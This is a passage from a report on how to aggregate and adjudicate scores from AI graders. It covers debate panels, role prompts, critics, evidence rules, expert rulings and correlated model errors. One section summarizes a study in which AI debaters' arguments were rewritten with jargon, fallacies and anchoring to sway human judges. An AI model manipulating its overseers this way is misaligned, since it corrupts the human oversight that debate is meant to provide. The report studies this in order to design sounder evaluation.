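*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested debate among small models, with at most 14 billion parameters each. The graders saw a question, a reference answer and a student model's solution, and decided whether the solution was correct. In a debate, three graders gave independent verdicts, then criticized and revised them for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, the majority decided.

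No debate matched its strongest member working alone. Three copies of Qwen3-4B reached 87.04% after debating, while one copy reached 87.81%. Phi-4-mini lost 0.69 points in the same comparison. The best debate among different models reached 84.52%, 3.29 points below its strongest member. Simple voting, unlike debate, did not hurt the top graders. The best three-member panel scored 89.61%, and the best single grader scored 89.55%.

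Laddha and colleagues suggest that a bare verdict of correct or incorrect gives graders little to discuss, so a confident but wrong grader can persuade one that was right. Debate may also have added little because every grader already had the most useful evidence, the reference answer.

### What roles do to scores

Many checks assign roles such as "strict" and "lenient" so that someone argues each side. Roles can change verdicts even without a debate. When Laddha and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to be lenient, its accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6%. A strict role lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7% when the model reasoned at length. Qwen3-14B, a stronger grader, hardly changed under any of six roles.

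*Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when such graders negotiate, using 600 Korean essays and 700 news summaries with human scores from 1 to 5. A strict and a lenient grader, both the same model, scored each text, then read each other's scores and reasons and revised their own four times. The final score was the average of the two. The table shows results averaged over six models. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference from the human scores.

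| Method | Mean score, essays | Typical error, essays | Mean score, summaries | Typical error, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.49 | – | 4.29 | – |
| One grader | 3.35 | 0.64 | 3.94 | 0.68 |
| One strict grader | 2.73 | 0.97 | 3.67 | 0.88 |
| Strict and lenient graders debate | 2.90 | 0.94 | 3.83 | 0.81 |
| Two neutral graders debate | 3.25 | 0.73 | 3.96 | 0.69 |
| Strict and lenient debate, scores hidden | 2.77 | 1.04 | 3.67 | 0.99 |

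The debate produced a final score well below the midpoint between the scores that strict and lenient graders gave on their own. The strict grader had instructions to assume that the text had flaws, and the lenient grader had instructions to accept criticism that identified real ones. Almost any essay has some real flaws, which may be why the strict grader had the advantage.

Replacing the roles with neutral instructions removed about 70% of the extra error on essays and nearly all of it on summaries. Song, Kim and colleagues therefore attribute the error more to the roles than to the debate. Anchoring, in which graders drift toward a number they have just seen, does not seem to explain it, because hiding the scores made the results worse.

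Strictness explains the low scores better than it explains the ranking of the essays. The rank correlation with human scores was 0.504 for a single grader and 0.499 for a single strict grader, so strictness alone left the order almost unchanged. The correlation fell to 0.451 when two neutral graders debated and to 0.424 when a strict and a lenient grader did. An evaluator could correct the strict grader's low scores with a constant offset, but this would not undo changes that a debate had made to the ranking.

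### Three roles, one model

In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) tested a panel that checks whether a text supports a claim. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat acted as a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert. They gave independent verdicts, read one another's arguments and voted again.

The skeptic could veto a claim only when the votes produced no majority, for example if one agent accepted the claim, one rejected it and one abstained. If the advocate and the expert both accepted a claim, the skeptic could not stop it. The skeptic therefore had the least power when it was the only one to have noticed a problem.

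Across six datasets, the panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 points higher than a single grader's to 4.4 points lower. Two of the gains were statistically reliable, but one of them was from 48.5% to 50.5% on a dataset where half the claims were supported and half were unsupported, so guessing would score 50%. The single grader was also a different model, GPT-5 mini, so these figures don't isolate the effect of debate. When Ji compared the panel with a reasoning model instead, the 8.5-point gain became a 1.3-point loss.

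Ji used numerical representations of the text to measure how much the panel's second-round arguments differed in meaning from its first-round arguments. The median distance was 0.07, where 0 means no new content. On one dataset, the panel caught 10.7 percentage points more of the unsupported claims than the single grader but accepted 6.7 points fewer of the supported ones. A stricter threshold for the single grader would have had a similar effect.

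The roles also produced less variety than their names suggest. The advocate's errors correlated with the expert's at 0.67 to 0.93, depending on the dataset. The skeptic was more independent on some datasets, but the other two could outvote it. Ji then tried seven sets of rewritten instructions on 120 new items. The best set corrected seven errors, all on items where the panel had previously abstained. Another 49 items stayed wrong under every set.

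Ji's results give some support to routing. A small statistical model used the first-stage verdicts, confidence and disagreement to predict where debate would do harm. On one dataset, debating every item lowered accuracy by about 2 points, while debating only the most promising 5% raised it by 0.6 points. In a follow-up with 50 items per dataset, routing cut the amount of text processed by 24 to 45% with no detectable loss of accuracy, although the sample was too small to rule one out.

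### When debate helped

Elasky and colleagues found much larger gains, but only with some models. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles with known answers. A strong model played both author and critic, and a weaker model from the same developer was the judge. In the comparison condition, the author defended its answer without a critic.

They measured macro-F1, which averages the deciding model's performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a model cannot score well by accepting everything. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often the deciding model had worked something out for itself when it reached a correct verdict.

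| Author and critic | Deciding model | Task | Gain from adding a critic | Deciding model checked for itself, without and with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
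| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | -0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

In the pairs that improved, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the deciding model was without help, and the deciding model checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Neither condition held in the two pairs that gained nothing, so the study can't show whether one alone would have been enough. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule, and the 14-point gain on programs shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

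When debate worked, the deciding model accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. The critics seldom invented objections. When they erred, they usually endorsed a wrong answer, which left the deciding model with two arguments for it and none against. These critics were free to agree. The study did not test critics told to attack every score, which might endorse fewer wrong answers but invent more objections.

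On the three successful pairs, stopping after the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as the full debate 94 to 99% of the time, so the later rounds added little. For an evaluator who wants a single score, one independent critique appears to work as well as a debate and takes much less computation.

The first condition also helps explain the failures elsewhere, since most of the failed debates used panels made of copies of one model, where no critic is clearly better than the rest. In the successful pairs, however, the deciding model's macro-F1 ended within 3 points of the critic's own. An evaluator who trusts the critic could therefore get nearly the same result by using its verdict directly, as a cascade to a stronger grader does. Debate has a clearer purpose when the evaluator doesn't trust the stronger model and wants a weaker one to check its claims.

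### Whether a different model finds what the first missed

A critic that is not better overall could still be useful if it catches different errors. Song (2026) tested this in *When Does a Second Model Help?* with 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. Models from several families looked for the errors, including Claude in a new session where it could not see the conversation in which it had written the text.

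In the main comparison, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 errors (56.7%) between them, while two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). This suggests that a second model helps, but GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. On the 29 texts with complete data, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance.

The two models found more of the same errors than independent reviewers would have. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. If they had worked independently, both would have found about 24 of the same errors and neither would have found 54, but neither found 65. Changing the model therefore recovered some missed errors, but fewer than an independent reviewer would have.

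Claude did better on programs, and the other models did better on tutorials. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest reviewer, scored below Claude overall when its prompt included both the text and the original request. Reviewers from other families also falsely reported that features or tools mentioned in the text didn't exist. A critic with older knowledge than the model it is checking could lower a score for this reason.

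These numbers are less certain than they look. The main comparison used only the first of three runs. Across all three, the mixed pairs found 45 to 57% of the errors and the Claude pairs found 30 to 43%. Software matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors, and Song did not check the matches by hand. The records of Claude's reviews lack the original model output, so nobody can verify them fully.

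### Evidence or more argument

Suppose the item with scores of 5, 7 and 8 is a program, and the grader that gave it a 5 reports that it crashes on an empty list. In a debate, the other graders judge whether this is plausible. The evaluator could instead run the program on an empty list. If it crashes, the two higher scores are probably too high, and if it doesn't, the objection is wrong. Similarly, looking up a source can settle a factual claim, and repeating a calculation can expose a bad step.

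Graders are less likely to correct a shared error by argument alone than with a source or a test result, which can contradict all of them at once. When they only argue, they interpret the same material with the same misconceptions. This would explain why Ji's panel mostly shifted its threshold and why debate did not improve essay scores, which facts can rarely settle.

Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, tested a rule that limits what a grader can do without evidence. The task was to choose among four answers to a question, so it resembles a contested verdict more than a contested score. For questions about facts, the rule works as follows:

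1. The most common answer is the default.
2. If the default doesn't appear word for word in the retrieved documents but the grader's preferred answer does, the grader's answer replaces it.
3. If neither appears, the system can use a newly derived answer, provided that this one appears in the documents.

For arithmetic, a verifier derives the answer again and checks it for consistency. The result replaces the default if the software can read it, regardless of the grader's preference.

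The main test used 500 arithmetic questions and 300 factual ones. A separate set of 30 factual questions tested the rule after its design was final. The table shows the share of answers that were exactly right.

| Method | Arithmetic | Facts | Facts, final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 55.4% | 15.3% | 13.3% |
| Most common answer | 55.8% | 15.3% | 20.0% |
| Grader chooses freely | 56.8% | 15.7% | 10.0% |
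| Evidence rule | 58.2% | 17.3% | 26.7% |

On the final test, the grader did worse than always returning the first answer would have. The evidence rule replaced the default on only 8 of the 30 questions and never replaced a right answer with a wrong one. However, the set is so small that the difference between 20.0% and 26.7% is two questions.

In the larger tests, the rule scored about 2 points higher than the most common answer, but this doesn't prove that evidence made the difference. The grader had also seen the documents for the factual questions, so the rule changed what it had to show without giving it more information. The rule could also return newly derived answers, which the other methods could not. Its lead over the grader was small enough to be due to chance on both sets.

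A word-for-word match is also a crude test of evidence, because it rejects correct paraphrases and accepts wrong answers that appear in the documents. If a question asks for the capital of Qatar and a retrieved page mentions both Doha and Dubai, both answers pass. Zhang and colleagues limit these errors by keeping the default whenever it passes, so a wrong answer can replace a correct default only if it appears in the documents and the default doesn't.

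The distinction between evidence and argument therefore fits much of the data but is too simple. Elasky and colleagues' critics used no outside material, yet they produced the largest gains of any study here. Their arguments pointed to things the deciding model could check, such as an input on which a program would fail or a puzzle example that didn't fit the proposed rule. The pairs in which the deciding model mostly summarized the critic gained nothing. The gains seem to depend on whether someone tests the objection, and a program run or a retrieved source makes the test harder to skip. None of these studies compared evidence with argument on the same contested scores, so the size of the advantage from evidence is unknown.

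With little extra effort, an evaluator can still require the critic to name a specific fault and say how to test it, and keep the panel's score unless the test confirms the fault. On this evidence, a debate among AI graders is hard to justify for essays and other work whose scores no test can settle.

### Items on which all the graders agree

Under the three-way rule, an item with scores of 8, 8 and 8 never reaches a critic, even if it deserves a 4. ProofAgent Harness would give these scores a confidence of 1, the highest possible. Hu and colleagues' debate would end before the graders had argued. Their proof that debate beats voting also assumes that at least one grader starts with the right reasoning.

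A check could help with such items. Elasky and colleagues gave every answer to a critic, disputed or not, and the successful critics exposed wrong answers that the deciding model would otherwise have accepted. But the critic has to notice what the graders missed. In Song's experiment, both models missed 65 of the 150 planted errors, so adding a second reviewer from another company would not have caught those.

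Zhang and colleagues' arithmetic test shows how many errors can remain when a system skips questions on which the answers agree. All four answers matched on 352 of the 500 questions, and the system returned those answers without a check. The most common answer was wrong on 221 questions. Even if it was wrong on all 148 questions where the answers differed, at least 73 of the unanimous answers, more than a fifth, were also wrong.

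Bousetouane's software has one warning that doesn't depend on disagreement. It flags a report when the scores on all the criteria are high and nearly equal, since the test may have been too easy or the graders may not have distinguished between the criteria. The warning would also flag an agent that really was good at everything, and it doesn't identify which score is wrong.

Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Scores of 8, 8 and 8 have a range of 0, the smallest possible, so a threshold low enough to send them to a check would send every other item as well.

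## What does an expert's ruling add?

The last stage of the three-way rule is expert adjudication, in which a qualified person's ruling replaces the panel's average. The expert may know something the graders don't, and can decide what an unclear rubric means. But experts make mistakes and often disagree with one another, and their rulings can depend on what they saw beforehand.

### Essay scoring

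Large exams have combined human and machine scores since long before language models graded text. The GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, adopted a program called e-rater to check the scores that people gave to essays. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) describe the procedure:

1. One person scores the essay, and e-rater also scores it.
2. If the two scores are close, the human score stands.
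3. If they are not, a second person reads the essay, and the final score is the average of the two human scores.

*Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts* (2012) gives 0.5 points as the threshold for bringing in a second reader. If the first reader gives an essay 4 and e-rater gives it 4.3, the final score is 4. If e-rater gives it 4.8 instead, a second reader scores the essay. If that reader gives it 5, the final score is 4.5, the average of the two readers' scores.

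E-rater's score is never counted in the result, so a bad one can change a mark only by prompting a second reading. In *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) argue for a system that does count the machine's score. Under the three-way rule, the graders' scores determine the result unless the item goes to an expert.

Texas also gives the machine more responsibility. An automated engine scores every written answer in the state's reading and language arts tests, and people then rescore some of them. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* lists three reasons for sending an answer to a person:

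- The answer is in a random sample of about 10%, which the agency uses to monitor the engine.
- The engine has flagged the answer or its score as unusual.
- The engine's confidence in its score is in the lowest tenth.

The human score is final. In spring 2024, people scored 28.2% of about 9.7 million answers. The engine did badly on the low-confidence answers, which suggests that its confidence was useful for deciding which answers to send to people.

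These engines are not general-purpose language models. The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that the Texas engine learned from 3,000 answers that had each gone through two rounds of human scoring. Still, anyone who uses AI graders would recognize some of the failures. Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that about one-third of the scores the Dallas school district challenged went up. This isn't the engine's overall error rate, because the district chose which tests to challenge and some scores would change even if one human scorer replaced another.

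Government Technology links about 1,400 incorrect scores in Massachusetts to AI grading errors. The problem was discovered after a teacher noticed that some students' scores didn't match their essays. One essay had received 0 out of 7, and a school official who reread it gave it 6. A routing rule can't send such an essay to an expert if nothing about its score looks unusual.

### Blind and informed rulings

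An evaluator can ask for a blind ruling, in which the expert doesn't see the graders' scores, or an informed one, in which the expert does. Texas uses blind rulings to keep the human and machine scores independent. An informed expert can read the graders' reasons and may notice something important in them, but may also anchor on the graders' scores.

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gives AI agents a day of office work in a simulated company, and a language model grades each agent on a list of pass-or-fail checks. Human reviewers ruled on 953 of these checks, first blind, then after seeing the grader's verdicts, and finally after discussing them with a second reviewer.

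| Stage | Reviewer agrees with grader | Two reviewers agree | Verdicts both reviewers reversed | Verdicts that split the reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 93.1% | 90.4% | 20 | 90 |
| After seeing the grader's verdicts | 96.3% | 94.0% | 6 | 56 |
| After discussion | 97.2% | 98.7% | 20 | 12 |

After the reviewers saw the grader's verdicts, the number of verdicts that both reversed fell from 20 to 6. Some reviewers may have been right to change their minds, since the grader quotes evidence they could have missed. But Barres and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the verdicts can only have made the reviewers agree more with the grader.

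Discussion brought the number of joint reversals back up to 20, though not necessarily on the same checks. The reviewers settled many of their disagreements, in some cases with both of them against the grader. If there had been only one reviewer, and that reviewer had seen the grader's verdict, nobody else would have been there to raise the objection again.

The simplest precaution is to record the expert's ruling before showing them anything from the graders. If the expert then changes the ruling, the evaluator can ask what evidence led to the change. The expert still benefits from the graders' reasons, and the evaluator can see how often those reasons change the result.

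The blind rulings also put a lower limit on the reviewers' error rate. Two reviewers disagreed on 9.6% of checks. If each check has one right answer, one of them was wrong every time they disagreed, so the average reviewer was wrong on at least 4.8% of checks. The true rate is higher if both reviewers sometimes made the same mistake. The earlier calculation of when a review is worth its cost assumed that the expert is wrong on 5% of items, which is therefore fairly optimistic.

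Human review still helped in this case, mainly by finding failures that the grader had missed. After discussion, two reviewers agreed on every check in 150 of the agents' workdays. The grader reached the same overall verdict on 142 of these and passed the other eight, which the reviewers had failed.

### When models have already argued the case

An item may reach the expert after an adversarial check fails to resolve the graders' disagreement. The expert could then receive the critic's arguments along with the item, and those arguments may be persuasive but wrong.

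Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how easily arguments can sway people. They took four detective stories with known solutions and had one model accuse the culprit while another accused an innocent suspect. In some debates, they rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a common weakness in human judgment, without changing the facts of the story. They made the arguments longer, added jargon or logical fallacies, or used anchoring.

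Each of 369 people read one debate and named the person they thought was guilty. The rewriting moved their rulings toward the manipulated side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is the change from an unmanipulated debate, so moving the manipulation from one side to the other would change the split by about 17 points. The four techniques had similar estimated effects, from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone.

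An expert might resist such arguments better. The participants were paid online volunteers who hadn't read the story, so they had to rely on the debaters' account of it. Liu and colleagues also kept only the manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six language models and moved none the other way, so an ordinary debate would probably have a smaller effect.

The result is still a good reason to control what the expert receives. Even an honest critic can cause this problem, since language models often write long, technical arguments. If the critic was told to attack the score, the expert may also see a strong case against it and little in its favor.

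The expert should therefore read the item and the rubric first and make a ruling. The evaluator can then give the expert a short list of specific claims from both sides to check, such as "the program crashes on an empty list". This order has the same purpose as withholding the graders' scores. No study in this report has tested it with experts who rule on disputed grades, so its benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

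### How much experts disagree

Disagreement among experts limits how reliable one expert's ruling can be. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) asked 16 practicing managers to rate ten AI-written business decisions from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The rank correlation between pairs of managers averaged 0.158 and ranged from -0.24 to 0.88.

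With correlations this low, the ruling depends heavily on which manager the evaluator asks. An average of several managers is more stable. If every pair of experts has a correlation of r, the reliability of the average of N experts is approximately

N × r / (1 + (N - 1) × r).

Reliability here means the correlation between the average ratings of two groups of managers of the same size. With r = 0.158, it is 0.16 for one manager, 0.36 for three and 0.75 for all 16. Most evaluators could ask three managers at most, and the average of three ratings would still depend a lot on chance.

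Part of the problem was the managers' high ratings, which averaged 4.58 out of 5 and left little room to tell good decisions from bad ones. A task with more varied answers might have produced better agreement.

A second study, *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026), collected about 3,100 scores for 307 product ideas from experts with at least five years of experience in the relevant field. The table gives the experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, in two of the three fields. A negative value means they agreed less than they would by chance.

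| Criterion | Language technology | Materials chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Technical validity | -0.03 | -0.28 |
| Innovativeness | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Competitive advantage | -0.08 | -0.02 |
| User need | -0.23 | 0.05 |
| Market size | 0.48 | 0.08 |

The experts agreed more about innovation than about technical validity, which is surprising because technical validity sounds like the more factual question. They used the same written rubric, so a rubric alone doesn't guarantee a shared standard.

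Hirota and colleagues argue that the experts agreed better about which ideas were above average. To measure this, they took each expert's above-median ideas and divided the number that two experts shared by the number that either had chosen. But this measure doesn't correct for chance. Two experts who each picked half the ideas at random would score about 0.33, and the reported values include 0.33 and 0.43, so some of the apparent agreement is no better than chance.

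Their evidence that individual experts are consistent is stronger. A language model predicted an expert's other scores better when it saw examples of that expert's past scores than when it saw examples from different experts. It may partly have learned how strict the expert was, but what it learned carried over to new ideas. An evaluator should therefore record who made each ruling and correct for differences in strictness, as with AI graders.

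Testing organizations use more readers to depend less on any one person. The GRE averages two human scores after a discrepancy. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) both scored each response from 0 to 3 and discussed any response on which their scores differed by at least 2 points. An evaluator could similarly get two blind rulings on each escalated item and arrange a discussion only if the rulings are far apart.

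### Comparing graders with experts

The managers' ratings also show how an AI grader can seem better than the experts when it is compared with their average. The grader's scores had a correlation of 0.715 with the average of the 16 managers' ratings, far above the 0.158 between two managers. Averaging removes many individual quirks, so the average is easier to match than any one manager's ratings.

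A fairer baseline would be the correlation between one manager and the average of the other 15. This would be about 0.34 if every pair of managers were equally correlated. The grader's correlation would still be higher, but by much less.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) makes this fairer comparison with real ratings. One of its datasets contains 400 commit messages, the notes programmers write to describe a change to their code. Six people rated each message from 0 to 4 for how well it explained the reason for the change. Their ratings differed by at least 2 points on half the messages.

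On these contested messages, GPT-4's agreement with the median human rating had an alpha of 0.63. When He and colleagues compared each of the six people with the median of the other five, the alpha was 0.57, and the difference could be due to chance. Comparing GPT-4's 0.63 with the alpha of 0.40 among the six people overstates its advantage, because the 0.40 doesn't measure agreement with a median.

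Selecting contested items can create a false advantage in another way. On summaries of computer code that had divided three human raters, GPT-4-turbo led the human baseline by 0.43. He et al. then replaced the grader with a person and used only the other two raters to pick the contested summaries. The person had a similar lead, 0.48 for summaries of Java code and 0.39 for Python. Raters necessarily show poor agreement on items chosen because they disagreed, so almost anyone outside the group looks good by comparison.

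Across all the items in the three datasets, the best graders from the original studies scored below the human baseline, although on one dataset the difference could have been due to chance. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better.

This selection effect would favor the expert under the three-way rule, because the rule selects items on which the AI graders disagree. Even an expert of ordinary ability would seem more reliable than the graders. To find out how reliable the rulings are, an evaluator needs a second expert to rule on some of the same items without seeing the first expert's rulings.

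### When another model makes the ruling

Some evaluators save money by having a stronger model decide only disputed cases, as the scientific coding benchmark mentioned earlier does with GPT-6 Astra. A test in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* shows the limits of this approach. Three inexpensive graders assessed 1,000 proofs, and a proof passed only if all three passed it. Their combined verdict differed from the human grader's on 121 proofs. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, then regraded 40 of these without seeing the earlier scores.

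| Dispute | Proofs regraded | GPT-5.5 sided with the human | GPT-5.5 sided with the graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders passed the proof, human failed it | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Graders failed the proof, human passed it | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 40 | 22 | 18 |

Disputes of the first kind made up only 45 of the 121 but were overrepresented in the sample. If the sample had matched the proportions in the full set, GPT-5.5 would have agreed with the human in about 52% of cases, which is close to an even split.

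GPT-5.5 is another AI grader with the same instructions, and it may share the first three graders' errors, so its ruling is best treated as a fourth vote. It does not establish that the human graders were wrong nearly half the time. A human expert can also be wrong, but is less likely to be wrong for the same reasons as the panel.

Many of these disputes also came from the scoring scale. The human graders could give any whole number from 0 to 7, but the models could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, and a proof needed 6 to pass. Of the 45 proofs that the models passed and the human failed, 32 had a human score of 4 or 5. For a proof that deserved a 5, a model had to give either 1 or 6. GPT-5.5 used the same limited scale, so when it also failed one of these proofs, it gave 0 or 1, and its scores differed from the human's by an average of 2.9 points. Allowing the models to use the whole scale would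 do more to reduce these disputes than adding another grader.

The other disagreements often depended on a single technical decision, such as whether a proof may cite a well-known theorem without proving it. A stronger model can give an opinion, but the answer depends on the standard the exam's organizers want to apply, which only they or an expert acting for them can decide.

### Facts, rubrics and values

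What an expert can add depends on the kind of dispute. If the graders disagree about whether a program works or a source supports a claim, there is a right answer, and an expert is useful if finding it takes special knowledge. The ruling should state the evidence so that someone else can check it. One expert may be enough for this kind of dispute.

If the graders interpret the rubric differently, the evaluator should rewrite it. Suppose a rubric tells graders to penalize "unsupported steps", and they disagree about a proof that cites a theorem. The evaluator should add a rule about citations and rescore every proof the rule affects, including those the graders agreed on.

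Ariel and Laban's study shows how specific such a rule can be. To find advice in which comforting language had replaced practical help, raters imagined deleting every purely supportive sentence and then judged whether a complete answer remained. Two outside raters applied this test to 191 responses. They reached a weighted kappa of 0.79 with each other, and their average reached 0.82 with Ariel and Laban's own scores. Two AI graders did worse, as their average reached a kappa of only 0.49 with the outside raters' average. The study didn't test a vaguer rubric, so it can't show how much of the human agreement came from the deletion test.

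Other disputes remain even when everyone knows the facts and understands the rubric. Two investors may agree about what a product does but disagree about whether enough people will want it. Similarly, in the blind stage of CoworkerBench, two reviewers agreed on 78.8% of answers about whether an agent had kept a confidence, compared with 91.3% of answers about other parts of office work.

Forcing a single score can misrepresent this kind of dispute. If one expert gives an output a 3 and another gives it a 9, neither would defend the average of 6. Discussion may produce an agreed score, but that score may only reflect which expert was more persistent. If both experts still hold their views after checking the facts and the rubric, the evaluator should record both scores. A leaderboard that needs one number can use the average and report the spread beside it.

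Recording each expert's score also lets testers treat contested items differently when evaluating AI graders. He and colleagues propose a measure that compares a grader with each person separately and gives more weight to items on which people agree. In the commit-message data, the half of the messages with the widest disagreement received only 17% of the weight. A grader therefore loses little for taking one side when experts are divided, and much more for missing something that nearly all of them see.

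## How often do AI graders make the same mistake?

A panel is more reliable than a single grader only if its members make different mistakes. Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, shows that the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right if each voter is usually right and the voters err independently. Independence means that, for a given right answer, learning that one voter is wrong doesn't change the chance that another is wrong.

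When researchers compare several AI graders with human labels, the graders are wrong on the same items far more often than they would be if their errors were independent. Similar training may have given them the same bias, but some items may also be hard for every grader, and some apparent mistakes may come from incorrect human labels.

### The effective number of graders

Suppose two graders are each wrong on 32% of items. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.32 × 0.32 = 10.2% of items. If their errors have a correlation of r, both are wrong on a share of

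p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 - p₁) × p₂(1 - p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. With r = 0.391, this is 18.7% of items, almost twice as many.

The effective number of graders expresses the same overlap as a panel size. If k graders have errors with variance σ² and a mean correlation of r, the average of their scores has an error variance of σ² × (1 + (k - 1) × r) / k. The average of n independent graders has an error variance of σ²/n. The two are equal when

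n = k / (1 + (k - 1) × r).

Nine graders whose errors have a correlation of r = 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent graders. Adding more graders with equally correlated errors would raise that number toward 1/r, which is about 2.6, but not above it.

| Graders on the panel | Effective number if r = 0.391 | Effective number if r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.68 | 2.14 |
| 5 | 1.95 | 2.78 |
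| 9 | 2.18 | 3.46 |
| 20 | 2.37 | 4.17 |
| 100 | 2.52 | 4.81 |
| No limit | 2.56 | 5.00 |

Five graders whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are more useful than any number of graders whose errors have a correlation of 0.391, so an evaluator gains more from finding graders that make different mistakes than from adding similar ones.

The effective number measures how much the graders duplicate one another, not how accurate they are. Nine excellent graders could have an effective number close to 1 if they made the same few mistakes.

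### Nine graders from seven companies

The correlation of 0.391 comes from Kohli's study of language inference. Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek each judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. For MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. Kohli also tested the models on 1,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench.

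Kohli then simulated a panel whose members had the same error patterns as the real graders but voted independently. The simulation accounted for differences in item difficulty, measured by the spread of the human labels.

| Dataset | Effective number of graders | Panel's accuracy | Best single grader | Predicted accuracy if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
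| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The prediction is as high as 94%, even though each grader was right only about 68% of the time, because MNLI has three possible labels. Independent graders would often split their wrong votes between the two wrong labels, so the right label could win with four votes out of nine. But the real graders tended to choose the same wrong label.

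The panel was wrong on about 9% of the MNLI items where all nine graders agreed and 36.9% of the 681 where they split, so their agreement was still informative. But all nine were wrong on 51 items. If the graders had been independent, only about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong, which is less than one item.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the outputs made little difference; the effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the graders to reason step by step before answering lowered it to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli suggests that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors.

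Better weighting didn't help much either. On MNLI, the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each grader's accuracy without human labels, did worse than a simple majority (70.7% against 72.0%). Weights based on measured accuracy reached 72.2%. Across the four datasets, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent graders. Weights that also used the correlations between graders closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. Removing a grader sometimes helped more. For six of the nine graders, Kohli found that leaving that one out raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI. Leaving out Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 points.

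People seem to make more varied mistakes. For each item, Kohli drew ten labels at random from the combined answers of all the human annotators, and found effective numbers of 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 on the three inference datasets. By the formula, the correlation between human errors was only 0.08 to 0.16. However, the ten labels didn't come from the same ten people on every item, so this method assumes that the annotators are interchangeable. The reference label also came from these annotators, so any view that the AI graders share and most people don't counts as a shared error.

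### Whether different models make different mistakes

Choosing graders from different companies, a common way to reduce shared errors, had little effect in Kohli's study. On MNLI, the average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.44 when they came from the same company and 0.39 when they came from different companies. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel of the best grader from each of the seven companies had an effective number of 1.93, below the average of 2.09 for all possible panels of seven.

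Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. Among questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

- On a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42%. Choosing among the wrong answers at random would give about 13%.
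- On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, it was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2 points on Helm. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where Kim and colleagues' estimates imply an agreement rate of about 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although neither company has announced any connection between the two models.

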